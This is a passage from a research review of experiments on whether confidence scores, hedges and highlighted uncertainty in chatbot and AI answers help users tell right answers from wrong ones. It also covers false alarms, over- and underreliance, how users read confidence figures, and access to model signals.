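The software limits come from companies' experience with their own developers, not from experiments, and readers might tolerate more or fewer false alarms from text flags. They might tolerate fewer because a flag from an internal signal gives no reason, and checking it means leaving the page to search. A code warning usually gives a reason, and the developer can often judge it from the code on the screen. But readers might tolerate more because they can ignore a faint underline, while a developer may have to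 deal with a warning before the code is accepted.

### False flags on machine-written text

The closest evidence on flags from an internal signal comes from translation. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 translators worked with no highlights or with one of three kinds of highlight. The first kind marked words whose log-probability under the translation model varied a lot when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network. The second came from a detector trained on human error labels, and the third marked passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

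The translators edited only 20% to 28% of the text highlighted by the two automatic methods. The researchers counted characters, so these figures aren't strictly precision: a translator who corrected a word's ending changed only part of the highlighted word. Even when the highlights were based on other professionals' edits, the translators changed only 26% to 37% of the marked text, so whether a flag counts as false evidently depends a good deal on the reader.

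Highlights also seem to have prompted some of the edits. Italian translators changed 25% of the text that the internal signal highlighted, while colleagues who saw no highlights changed 11% of the same text. Some of the extra edits may have been improvements, but others may have altered text that was fine, so measuring a flag's precision by how often users act on it can make the flag look better than it is.

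Translators complained that the highlights were "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Yet those who had highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed statements and altered numbers. The internal signal highlighted all 13 of these errors. With so few errors, and only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, people can work better with a flag even if they dislike it and doubt its accuracy. Translators are paid to read every sentence, so they could benefit from the right flags without depending on them, but a chatbot user who grows tired of false flags may stop checking anything.

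To study how needless warnings affect ordinary users, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each and later revealed whether it was correct. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 when it was right. High confidence in a wrong answer hurt trust more than low confidence in a right one, and the researchers suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But most of that difference probably comes from whether the answer was correct.

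Ratings that people gave before they learned the truth better show the warning's effect. Low confidence reduced the perceived accuracy of an answer from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, and the effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. One needless warning therefore reduces a correct answer's credibility only slightly. Each person saw only one answer, so the experiment could not measure the effect of four false flags per answer over weeks of use. A company could measure that by showing flags to a random group of users and recording how often they check flagged passages in the first week and in the tenth.

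## Whether users decide better when they see uncertainty

Premise 4 is that people who see flags decide better. Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments on how people respond to seeing a model's uncertainty, and the results conflict. In one experiment, coloured numbers doubled the share of right decisions on a hard task. In another, highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them more accurate.

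### Accepting too much and accepting too little

A user can accept or reject an AI system's answer, and the answer can be right or wrong.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| User rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's wrong answers, *underreliance* means rejecting its right ones, and *appropriate reliance* means avoiding both. Agreement with the AI is only a rough measure of reliance, because the user might have reached the same answer alone. So in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had people answer each question before and after seeing the AI's advice, and analysed only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. They compared how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. If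 the two rates are equal, people aren't telling good advice from bad.

A warning can reduce overreliance without changing the accuracy of users' decisions. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User's final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 45 + 20 = 65 |
| With a warning | 37 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 37 + 28 = 65 |

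Overreliance falls from 60% of the wrong answers to 44%. But the user also rejects eight more right answers, which cancels the gain. If b is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then

change in accuracy = b × fall in acceptance of wrong answers − (1 − b) × fall in acceptance of right answers.

Both falls are 16 percentage points, so accuracy doesn't change when b is 0.5. If only 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, the same falls would lower accuracy from 85% to 72%. The formula applies to yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. With five options, someone can reject one wrong answer and pick another.

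### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest improvement from worded uncertainty, in an experiment with 404 American crowdworkers. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that four of these answers were right and four were wrong.

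In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers wrote the hedges and assigned them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
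|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had similar effects, but these were too small to be statistically significant. The last two columns, from an exploratory analysis, suggest that first-person hedges reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, although people who saw them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

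The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general. They can't have helped by pointing to errors, because they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Even when the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the first-person group got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. People in the first-person group also reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

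Extra care helped because the AI was often wrong and searching worked well. The people without AI nearly always searched, and they were the most accurate group. They also took less time per question than the people who saw the AI's unhedged answers (1.6 minutes versus 2.1).

The experiment also tested whether people take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is true, and found little evidence that they do. In the impersonal group, people got 33% of the questions right when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the same as in the group that saw no hedges.

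### Highlights from real token probabilities

Scripted hedges show how people react to doubt, but a product would need a real signal of the model's uncertainty. Three experiments highlighted text in a model's answers based on its own token probabilities, and each had a different outcome.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) got the best result in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 120 crowdworkers to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, using a search tool built on GPT-3. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given its token a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red measurements, with the rest in green.

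On two easy comparisons, people did about equally well whether they saw plain text, red only, or red and green. On a third, where the tool usually got a measurement wrong, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red only and 58% of those who saw red and green. Most people who saw colours asked the tool at least one follow-up question on this task, while most who saw plain text decided after their first.

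The researchers had arranged the task so that the colours and asking a second time would both help. In a hidden prompt, they gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. The model's errors therefore tended to come with low probabilities, and anyone who asked again got better information. If the model had confidently stated an outdated fact, the colours would not have flagged it and asking again would not have corrected it. The experiment is good evidence that people can use an accurate signal, but it doesn't show that token probabilities are usually accurate.

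Bo and colleagues used highlights that were less closely related to error. They asked 400 crowdworkers each to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. The advice came from GPT-4o and was equally likely to be good or bad. Words with a logprob below −1 (a probability below about 0.37) appeared in red, and those between −1 and −0.5 in pink. The researchers tidied the highlights by hand, for instance extending them to whole words. They also generated both right and wrong advice for each logic question, so the wrong advice was not necessarily a mistake the model would have made by itself.

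On the logic questions, highlights reduced the share of wrong advice that people adopted from 56% to 38%, and the share of right advice from 66% to 52%. The second drop was not statistically significant. Final accuracy did not change significantly either, much as in the invented example above. On the jar task, highlights made people less likely to adopt helpful advice in full (30% instead of 47%). People also gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the logic advice than after a right one, though this difference was significant only with highlights.

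A plain reminder to verify the information did better than the highlights. With the reminder, people adopted 71% of the right advice on the logic questions and 44% of the wrong advice. Of the three interventions, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between these rates. This weakens the case for flags, because the same reminder appeared under both good and bad advice. Like the random hedges, it may have prompted people to use their own judgement. But the result was only just significant, Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task. People may also stop noticing the reminder after a week.

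Villavicencio and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They gave 192 American adults with no medical occupation eight yes-or-no medical questions, along with answers that GPT-4o-mini had generated in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw words shaded red according to their token probabilities. A third saw a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw a single score for the whole answer. The model had stated both kinds of score itself.

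Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. These increases cancelled out, so accuracy was about 65% in both groups. The shading did not significantly change how often people followed links or searched. The researchers suggest that word-level cues provide "local reassurance". A reader who sees a few red words in an answer may conclude that the rest is sound.

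### What the highlights marked

Highlighting is useful only if it marks the part of an answer that the user needs to change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing two ways of highlighting the same code. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected errors in three pieces of code written by OpenAI's Codex model. They saw one piece without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

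One of the three programs was supposed to convert a number to base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every result. The highlights based on edits marked only the "0". The probability highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in several ways. This is the same problem as with "car" and "vehicle", but here it takes up working time.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
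|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability highlights, which gave no benefit over plain code on any measure. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant with only 30 people, though they look large. The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already repaired the same code. A product would have to predict edits to code nobody has seen before. Since every piece of code was faulty, the experiment could not show whether highlights make programmers rewrite code that works.

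Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested how much people benefit from accurate error highlights. Twelve people answered questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI-written summaries, 63% of which contained at least one planted error. GPT-5 compared each sentence with the documents and highlighted any that the documents contradicted or didn't support. It highlighted all 104 of the planted false or unsupported sentences, and 85% of its highlights were right.

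People answered 78% of the questions correctly without highlights and 84% with them. With separate colours for contradictions and unsupported statements, they answered 87.5% correctly, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The highlights came from an outside check by GPT-5, which had also written the text, rather than from an internal signal. The result is still encouraging for any flag as accurate as these highlights, though the best probes on long answers are well below that accuracy.

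The researchers then gave the same people 20 more summaries and reversed the labels on half of them. Accuracy was 90% on summaries with correct highlights and 79% on those with reversed ones. The two sets contained different questions, and everyone did this part last, so the highlights may not explain the whole gap. But false highlights probably misled people, even though they could open the documents with one click and had been told that highlighted text was not necessarily wrong.

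### Whether people could check

Even a correct warning leaves the user with the job of finding the right answer. How easy this was varied greatly between the experiments.

| Experiment | Origin of the signal | AI output with errors | How people could check | Correct without and with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Hedges written by researchers | Half of the answers | Links and web search | 64%, 73% (first person) |
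| Spatharioti and colleagues | GPT-3 token probabilities | Usually one task in three | Asking the tool again | 26%, 53–58% (hard task) |
| Bo and colleagues | GPT-4o token probabilities | Half of the advice | Own reasoning only | No significant change |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini token probabilities | Half of the answers | Links and web search | 66%, 65% (words) |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Codex token probabilities | All of the code | Running tests | 38%, 30% (not significant) |
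| Kamei and colleagues | Comparison with documents | 63% of the summaries | Opening the documents | 78%, 84–88% |

Token probabilities improved decisions in only one of the four experiments that used them, the car task, where a second question was enough to get the correct measurement. Of the 31 people who saw colours and began the hard task with a direct comparison of the two cars, only 15 asked a useful follow-up question. On the preceding task, where the first answer was right, 5 of 24 did. The colours prompted extra checking mostly on the answer that needed it.

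Participants in the logic experiment had no such help, because the researchers asked them not to use outside sources. On their own, they got only 36% of the questions right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Someone who can't solve a question can't easily judge advice about it either, so they can do little with a highlight except trust the advice less. This may be why the highlights lowered acceptance of both good and bad advice.

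Web search doesn't always solve the problem. The medical questions were deliberately hard to look up, and one participant in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues said they had checked carefully and felt very confident, but got only half of the answers right. A flag would be more useful to someone with a simpler question, such as the date of a court ruling.

Some displays also reduce checking. When people saw uncertainty scores for separate reasoning steps, they clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. The researchers think people treated the scores as a substitute for checking. However, this group saw the steps in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, so the arguments themselves may have discouraged checking. The model also generated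 these scores as text, so the result may not apply to scores from token probabilities or a probe.

Access to the facts can help users as much as a warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people decided whether to accept an AI partner's placements. People decided best when the partner's messages were hedged and they could see the board. When the messages were generic, they accepted almost everything. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less overreliance. A link beside a doubtful claim may therefore help users more than a colour alone.

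Showing users the evidence for an answer may not change how they act. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. People trusted the model significantly less with this interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. A product team that measures only trust could easily conclude, wrongly, that the warning had worked.

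People's initial attitude to AI probably matters too, because a warning adds less when they are already suspicious. In the medical experiment with hedges, in September 2023, people who saw no uncertainty accepted about 67% of the wrong answers. In the later experiment with shaded words, the comparable group accepted about 52%, and many of them said they checked because they already knew that AI makes mistakes. The two groups also differed in education and in the tools on their screens, so the change may not be a trend.

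### When the AI is wrong half the time

A serious objection to these experiments is that the AI in them is wrong far more often than a real product. The best chatbots in the BBC news audit made errors on fewer than 7% of multiple-choice questions, and about 30% of the longer answers in NewsBench contained an error. In the experiments, the error rate was usually 50% or more. When an AI is wrong that often, almost anything that makes people more suspicious of it will look useful.

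Researchers have a practical reason for including so many errors. If an AI system were wrong 5% of the time, a person who answered eight questions would see 0.4 errors on average. An experiment with that error rate would need ten times as many answers as one with a 50% error rate to observe the same number of reactions to errors.

The table below applies the accuracy formula to effects from three of the experiments to estimate roughly what would happen with fewer errors. This assumes that people would react to each right or wrong answer as they did in the laboratory. For the logic questions, the table counts right decisions about whether to follow advice rather than correct final answers.

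| Comparison | Change in acceptance of right answers | Change in acceptance of wrong answers | Effect if half are wrong | Effect if one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges, compared with a group without hedges | +2 points | −15 points | +8 points | +3 points |
| Impersonal hedges, hedged answers compared with others | −12 points | −15 points | +2 points | −9 points |
| Highlights on logic questions | −14 points | −18 points | +2 points | −11 points |
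| Highlighted words in medical answers | +6 points | +6 points | 0 points | +5 points |

Several of the underlying changes were not statistically significant, so the exact figures are unreliable. But when the AI is usually right, the gains from two of the warnings turn into large losses because people reject so many good answers. The highlighted words would appear to improve accuracy, because users would accept more answers and most of those would be right, but they would also accept more wrong ones. A company should therefore measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, especially where one wrong answer can do serious harm.

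The objection is weaker for a flag that appears only on suspicious answers. For those answers, b in the formula is the flag's precision, the share of flagged statements that are wrong, rather than the product's overall error rate. If that share is 44%, as in the example with 4 invented details out of 40, flagged statements are wrong almost as often as the answers in the laboratory. The experiments then give a fair idea of how people would treat flagged statements, but not the many unflagged ones.

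The results for hedged answers can be turned into a minimum precision. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and of right answers by 11.7. These two effects balance when

precision = 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 15.2) = 43%.

With first-person hedges, the same calculation gives about 30%. The example detector's precision is 15% when one detail in 40 is invented, so either hedge would lead to more wrong rejections than right ones. These break-even points are uncertain because they come from small differences in an exploratory analysis. The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight, which would be wrong for a drug dose.

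People may also check answers less when errors are rare, so the experiments could underestimate overreliance. The car experiments come closest to testing this, because the tool was reliable until the last task. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 90 people compared five pairs of cars using either an AI tool or an ordinary search engine. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On the fifth, where the AI tended to confuse the figures for cargo space with the seats up and down, only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who got a wrong answer from the AI asked about the same cars again. People who have had months of good answers from a chatbot might be even less likely to check, so a flag could help them more.

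### Probes and long-term use

None of these experiments used flags from a probe on a model's hidden states, and no published study appears to have shown people such flags on live answers. Results for token probabilities may underestimate how much probe flags could help. Like the highlights based on programmers' edits, a probe learns from examples of errors, so it should mark fewer harmless wording choices than token probabilities do. But its false flags would fall on correct names and dates, and a reader who can't check a flagged date may reject it.

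The experiments were also too short for people to learn how often the flags were right or to develop alarm fatigue. The median participant in the logic and bean-jar study finished in under ten minutes, and both medical experiments took 20 to 25 minutes. Most participants other than the programmers were crowdworkers answering questions that didn't affect their own lives. Someone asking about their own medicine has a stronger reason to check the answer, and perhaps also a stronger wish to believe a convenient one.

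There seems to be no published field experiment that compares chatbot users with and without uncertainty flags over weeks of ordinary use. The translation study by Sarti and colleagues is the closest substitute, but the translators could read the source text and judge whether a highlighted word was wrong. Many people turn to a chatbot because they can't make that kind of judgment themselves.

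## How users interpret confidence displays

Users who can't judge an answer can still act on a warning about it if they know what the warning means. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. One mock-up showed a confidence of 85% under one reply and 30% under another. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence figure measures.

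### Four readings of "85% confident"

The interviewees gave four main explanations, and each calls for a different action.

| Reading of "85% confident" | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Decide whether a 15% risk is acceptable |
| 85% of the answer is right | Look for the part that is wrong |
| 85% of the answer matches its source | Find out whether the source is reliable and up to date |
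| The AI has already checked the answer | Do nothing |

Users can read an 85% confidence score on a long answer as either the chance that the whole answer is right or the share of its details that are right. If the answer has 40 details, a share of 85% means that six are wrong and the reader should look for them, while an 85% chance that the whole answer is right means that there are probably no errors to find. A developer who scores each detail separately can easily cause this confusion. If each of the 40 details has an 85% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that they are all right is 0.85⁴⁰, or about 0.15%.

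The most dangerous of the four beliefs is that the AI has already checked its answer. One interviewee explained high confidence as "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." No internal signal justifies this belief, because computing such a signal doesn't involve comparing the answer with outside evidence. Researchers can train a probe to estimate whether a statement matches its source, but a statement that matches an outdated source can still be wrong.

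Several interviewees switched between interpretations during a single conversation, so a developer can't solve the problem by asking each user which one they prefer. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, and the researchers' later survey had no question about it.

Explaining the figure is an obvious remedy. Interviewees asked for this, as did some participants in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. One participant wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined." The little evidence on whether explanations help is discouraging. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations of the AI's uncertainty did not change how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. But those results don't show whether people understood the figure better, and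 a one-line definition might still prevent the worst misreadings.

### How people translate a percentage

People who do read a percentage as the chance of being right still don't take it at face value. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence. People then judged whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so only the confidence could help. The researchers described people's judgements with the formula

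ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)),

where c is the displayed confidence and v is the accuracy people expect. A positive b means trusting the AI more than the figure warrants, and a w below 1 means reacting too weakly to differences between figures. Before people had any feedback, the average b was 0.60 and the average w was 0.69. With these values, people take 50% confidence to mean about 65% accuracy. The same formula turns 85% into 86% but 30% into 50%, so a figure that the developer intends as a strong warning looks like an even chance.

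People can learn to correct for badly calibrated confidence scores. Over 50 rounds with immediate feedback, those with an overconfident AI went from 55% to 87% correct judgements. With a reversed scale, where high confidence meant a likely error, 44% of people were still below 60% correct in the last 20 rounds. Chatbot users rarely get feedback after every answer, and many people don't notice when a score is misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of people working with an overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. Developers therefore can't rely on users to correct a badly calibrated percentage.

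### A large experiment with small effects

Most people say they want confidence information. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

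Their experiment with 5,151 adults followed a month later. Each screenshot showed one answer, right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, in one of six versions:

- no indicator
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a remark that plant experts agree

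High and low confidence appeared equally with right and wrong answers, so the display contained no information about correctness.

People rated high-confidence answers slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62), a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount. An arbitrary confidence level affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, which mostly shows how little people could tell about accuracy from the answer itself.

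The form of the display also mattered little, but percentages produced the lowest initial trust, significantly below labels and source icons, even though most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Trust may have been lower because "85%" makes the 15% chance of error explicit, while "high confidence" does not. The researchers suggest that indicators worked less well for medical answers, but participants rated those answers lower overall, and the test of perceived accuracy found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic.

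After people learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the displays disappeared. Trust in right and wrong answers now differed by almost two standard deviations. The displays are still useful before that point, when readers are deciding whether to check an answer, but a warning adds nothing once they know whether the answer is right.

The experiment could not measure that value because participants rated screenshots, had no sources to open and made no decision that depended on the answer. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot and therefore an interest in how users respond to warnings.

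### Whether higher trust is a success

Researchers often judge a display by asking people how much they trust the AI. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) did this in two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. In the first, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's films next to a source text they were told to treat as accurate. They saw the plain answer, then six versions with factuality scores. These versions coloured every part of the answer from red to green, highlighted only the doubtful parts, or printed a number beside each part. Each style had two versions, one for short terms and one for whole phrases.

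Participants in both experiments liked the display that coloured every phrase best. On a seven-point scale, it raised trust from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second, which used a medical and a workplace question. Participants also found the answer easier to check with coloured phrases, though this improvement was significant only in the first experiment. In the second, they found an answer with numbers beside every term harder to check than plain text.

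Trust rose even though about half of the Beyoncé answer was wrong. The question was about trust in the AI system, and a system that correctly marks its mistakes deserves more trust than one that leaves them unmarked. The rise is therefore good only if the marks are accurate. They were accurate here because the researchers had written the errors themselves and assigned the scores by hand or by comparison with a correct version.

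A real detector would make the favourite design riskier. If 4 of 40 details were invented, a detector with 70% recall would miss an average of 1.2 of them. Those details would look like ordinary text if the product highlighted only doubtful phrases, but if it coloured everything, they would be green, and a reader who trusts the colours would have more reason to believe them than if the text had no colours.

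The method may also have inflated the rise in trust, because everyone saw the plain version first and knew the later ones contained extra help. The 30 people who had initially thought the answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the scores, while the others raised it. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores helped people adjust their trust appropriately. Some of the change is probably regression to the mean, since people whose first rating is unusually high or low tend to give a more moderate one the second time.

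Highlighting errors did not raise trust when separate groups saw the plain and highlighted text. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 colleagues AI-written biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. Trust was 3.23 out of 5 with the errors highlighted and 3.22 with plain text. Removing the errors raised it to 3.87, and so did making them vaguer, for example by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s". The increase in trust was justified because the revised text contained no known errors.

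People with highlights also judged the fewest statements from the biographies correctly, 66%, compared with 86% when the errors were removed and 90% when they were made vague. People with plain text judged 78% correctly, which was not significantly different from any of the other groups. These results seem to favour hiding errors over highlighting them, but the study used human labels to find the errors. A probe would also remove true details, and readers of the vague version would not know that anything had changed.

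Trust ratings can also fail to reflect changes in behaviour. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, average confidence in the AI's answers stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 out of 5 whatever the display, even though people who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often. An average can't show whether a display works, because the right amount of trust depends on the answer. Measuring how much more people trust right answers than wrong ones would be more informative.

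### What readers infer from wording and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered questions from academic exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the model's confidence. For exam questions, the researchers measured that confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

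The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, and on the exam questions they were usually too high. A display could give users the information they lack. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high. Most products have fewer low-confidence answers, which makes right and wrong ones harder to separate.

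In a further experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose clearly with each step. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, were more convincing than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and a bare statement of the answer and the level of certainty was the least convincing. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). A warning in a long answer therefore has to counteract the credibility that length adds.

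Steyvers and colleagues tested whether wording can convey an internal signal by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" for a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary readers can understand an internal signal if a product translates it into words. But it comes from sorting the data afterwards, not from testing a system with users. The instruction to sound unsure also led the models to add reasons for doubt, so the opening phrase may not explain the whole effect.

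Better understanding did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. They could see that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it.

### Comparing the forms of display

A product can present the same confidence signal as a number, a label, a colour or a phrase. A source link gives the reader somewhere to check the answer but doesn't show how uncertain the model was.

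| Form | What it shows | What researchers still need to test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | An exact probability, if the score is calibrated | Whether a short definition prevents misreadings |
| Label | A rough level of confidence | How many errors people expect under "low confidence" |
| Colour | Where in the text the doubt lies | How people respond to a real probe's mistakes |
| Wording | A level of doubt in everyday language | Whether people still notice it after weeks of use |
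| Source link | Where to look for evidence | Whether links reassure people who never open them |

Numbers suit users who have to weigh a risk, but they are the hardest display for developers to maintain because they must stay accurate on new material. Labels need less precision, but "low" could mean a 10% chance of error to one reader and a 70% chance to another. Expressing confidence in a sentence leaves the same ambiguity, and it also makes the product's score look like the model's own opinion, which readers may already have learned to ignore.

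Colour can show which part of a long answer is suspicious, but not what is wrong with it. Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to mark anything doubtful in AI-written texts. The participants marked single words, whole passages and connections between facts, such as whether a man of Italian ancestry had grown up in San Francisco. A reader who saw "San Francisco" shaded red would not know whether to doubt the city or the connection. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some people found shaded words a useful guide, while others called them "visual noise".

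Users favor source links most. Interviewees often treated low confidence as a reason to look at the sources, and they wanted to see the relevant excerpt without leaving the chat. In the large experiment, source icons with a sentence about confidence got the highest rating for helping people evaluate the answer, 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the speech bubble. However, participants saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the icons impressed them without providing any evidence. Links in a real product could have the same effect on users who don't open them.

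None of these studies compared all five forms using the same signal and a task in which people had to act on the answer. The evidence favours combining colour to show where the doubt is, a few words to explain it and a link to check it, but researchers have yet to test this combination with a real internal signal.

### Confident errors and needless doubts

A display can mislead users by showing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The interviewees found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. One said of a confident error, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

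*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this difference with a betting game. People saw 60 answers to made-up questions, each with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then found out whether they were correct. For one group, the scores were informative throughout. For the others, answers 11 to 15 were either all wrong with high confidence or all right with low confidence.

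The five confident errors reduced the average bet from 7 cents to 5, and bets stayed low long after the scores had become informative again. Needless doubts reduced bets much less, but they reduced later earnings almost as much. People went on to earn 4.2 cents per question after needless doubts and 4.0 after confident errors, compared with 5.2 if the scores had always been informative. A company that monitors only users' trust would underestimate the harm that needless warnings do. In a follow-up, a single confident error had no significant effect on bets, but three did.

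Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell more after high confidence (0.57 points) than after low confidence (0.41 points). Part of this difference may be because high confidence had made people more favourable at the start, so their trust had more room to fall once they knew the truth.

These results seem to favour cautious displays, but caution also makes readers doubt more correct statements, especially when most statements are right. A better way to limit confident errors may be to mark doubtful passages and leave the rest plain, instead of labelling it "high confidence" or colouring it green. This works only if readers don't assume that unmarked text is correct. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) offers some reassurance, because people did not think an AI was more confident in its definite answers when it had refused to answer other questions. But a refusal is much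 more noticeable than a missing mark, and readers who have found the marks reliable for months might start to treat unmarked text as safe.

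## Who can read the signal, and how quickly

A product that marks only doubtful passages needs a score for each passage while the user is still reading. Many companies can't compute this score because they build on closed models whose hidden states only the provider can read. Premise 5 therefore depends on who runs the model, what the provider releases, and how long a score takes to arrive.

### Three levels of access

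Developers reach a closed model through the provider's *API* (application programming interface), which takes text and returns text, plus anything else the provider chooses to include. A developer who hosts an open model runs it on their own or rented machines and can record anything it computes.

| | Answer text | Logprobs | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a closed model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
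| Developer using a closed model | Yes | From some models, in some settings | No |
| Developer hosting an open model | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually with extra code |

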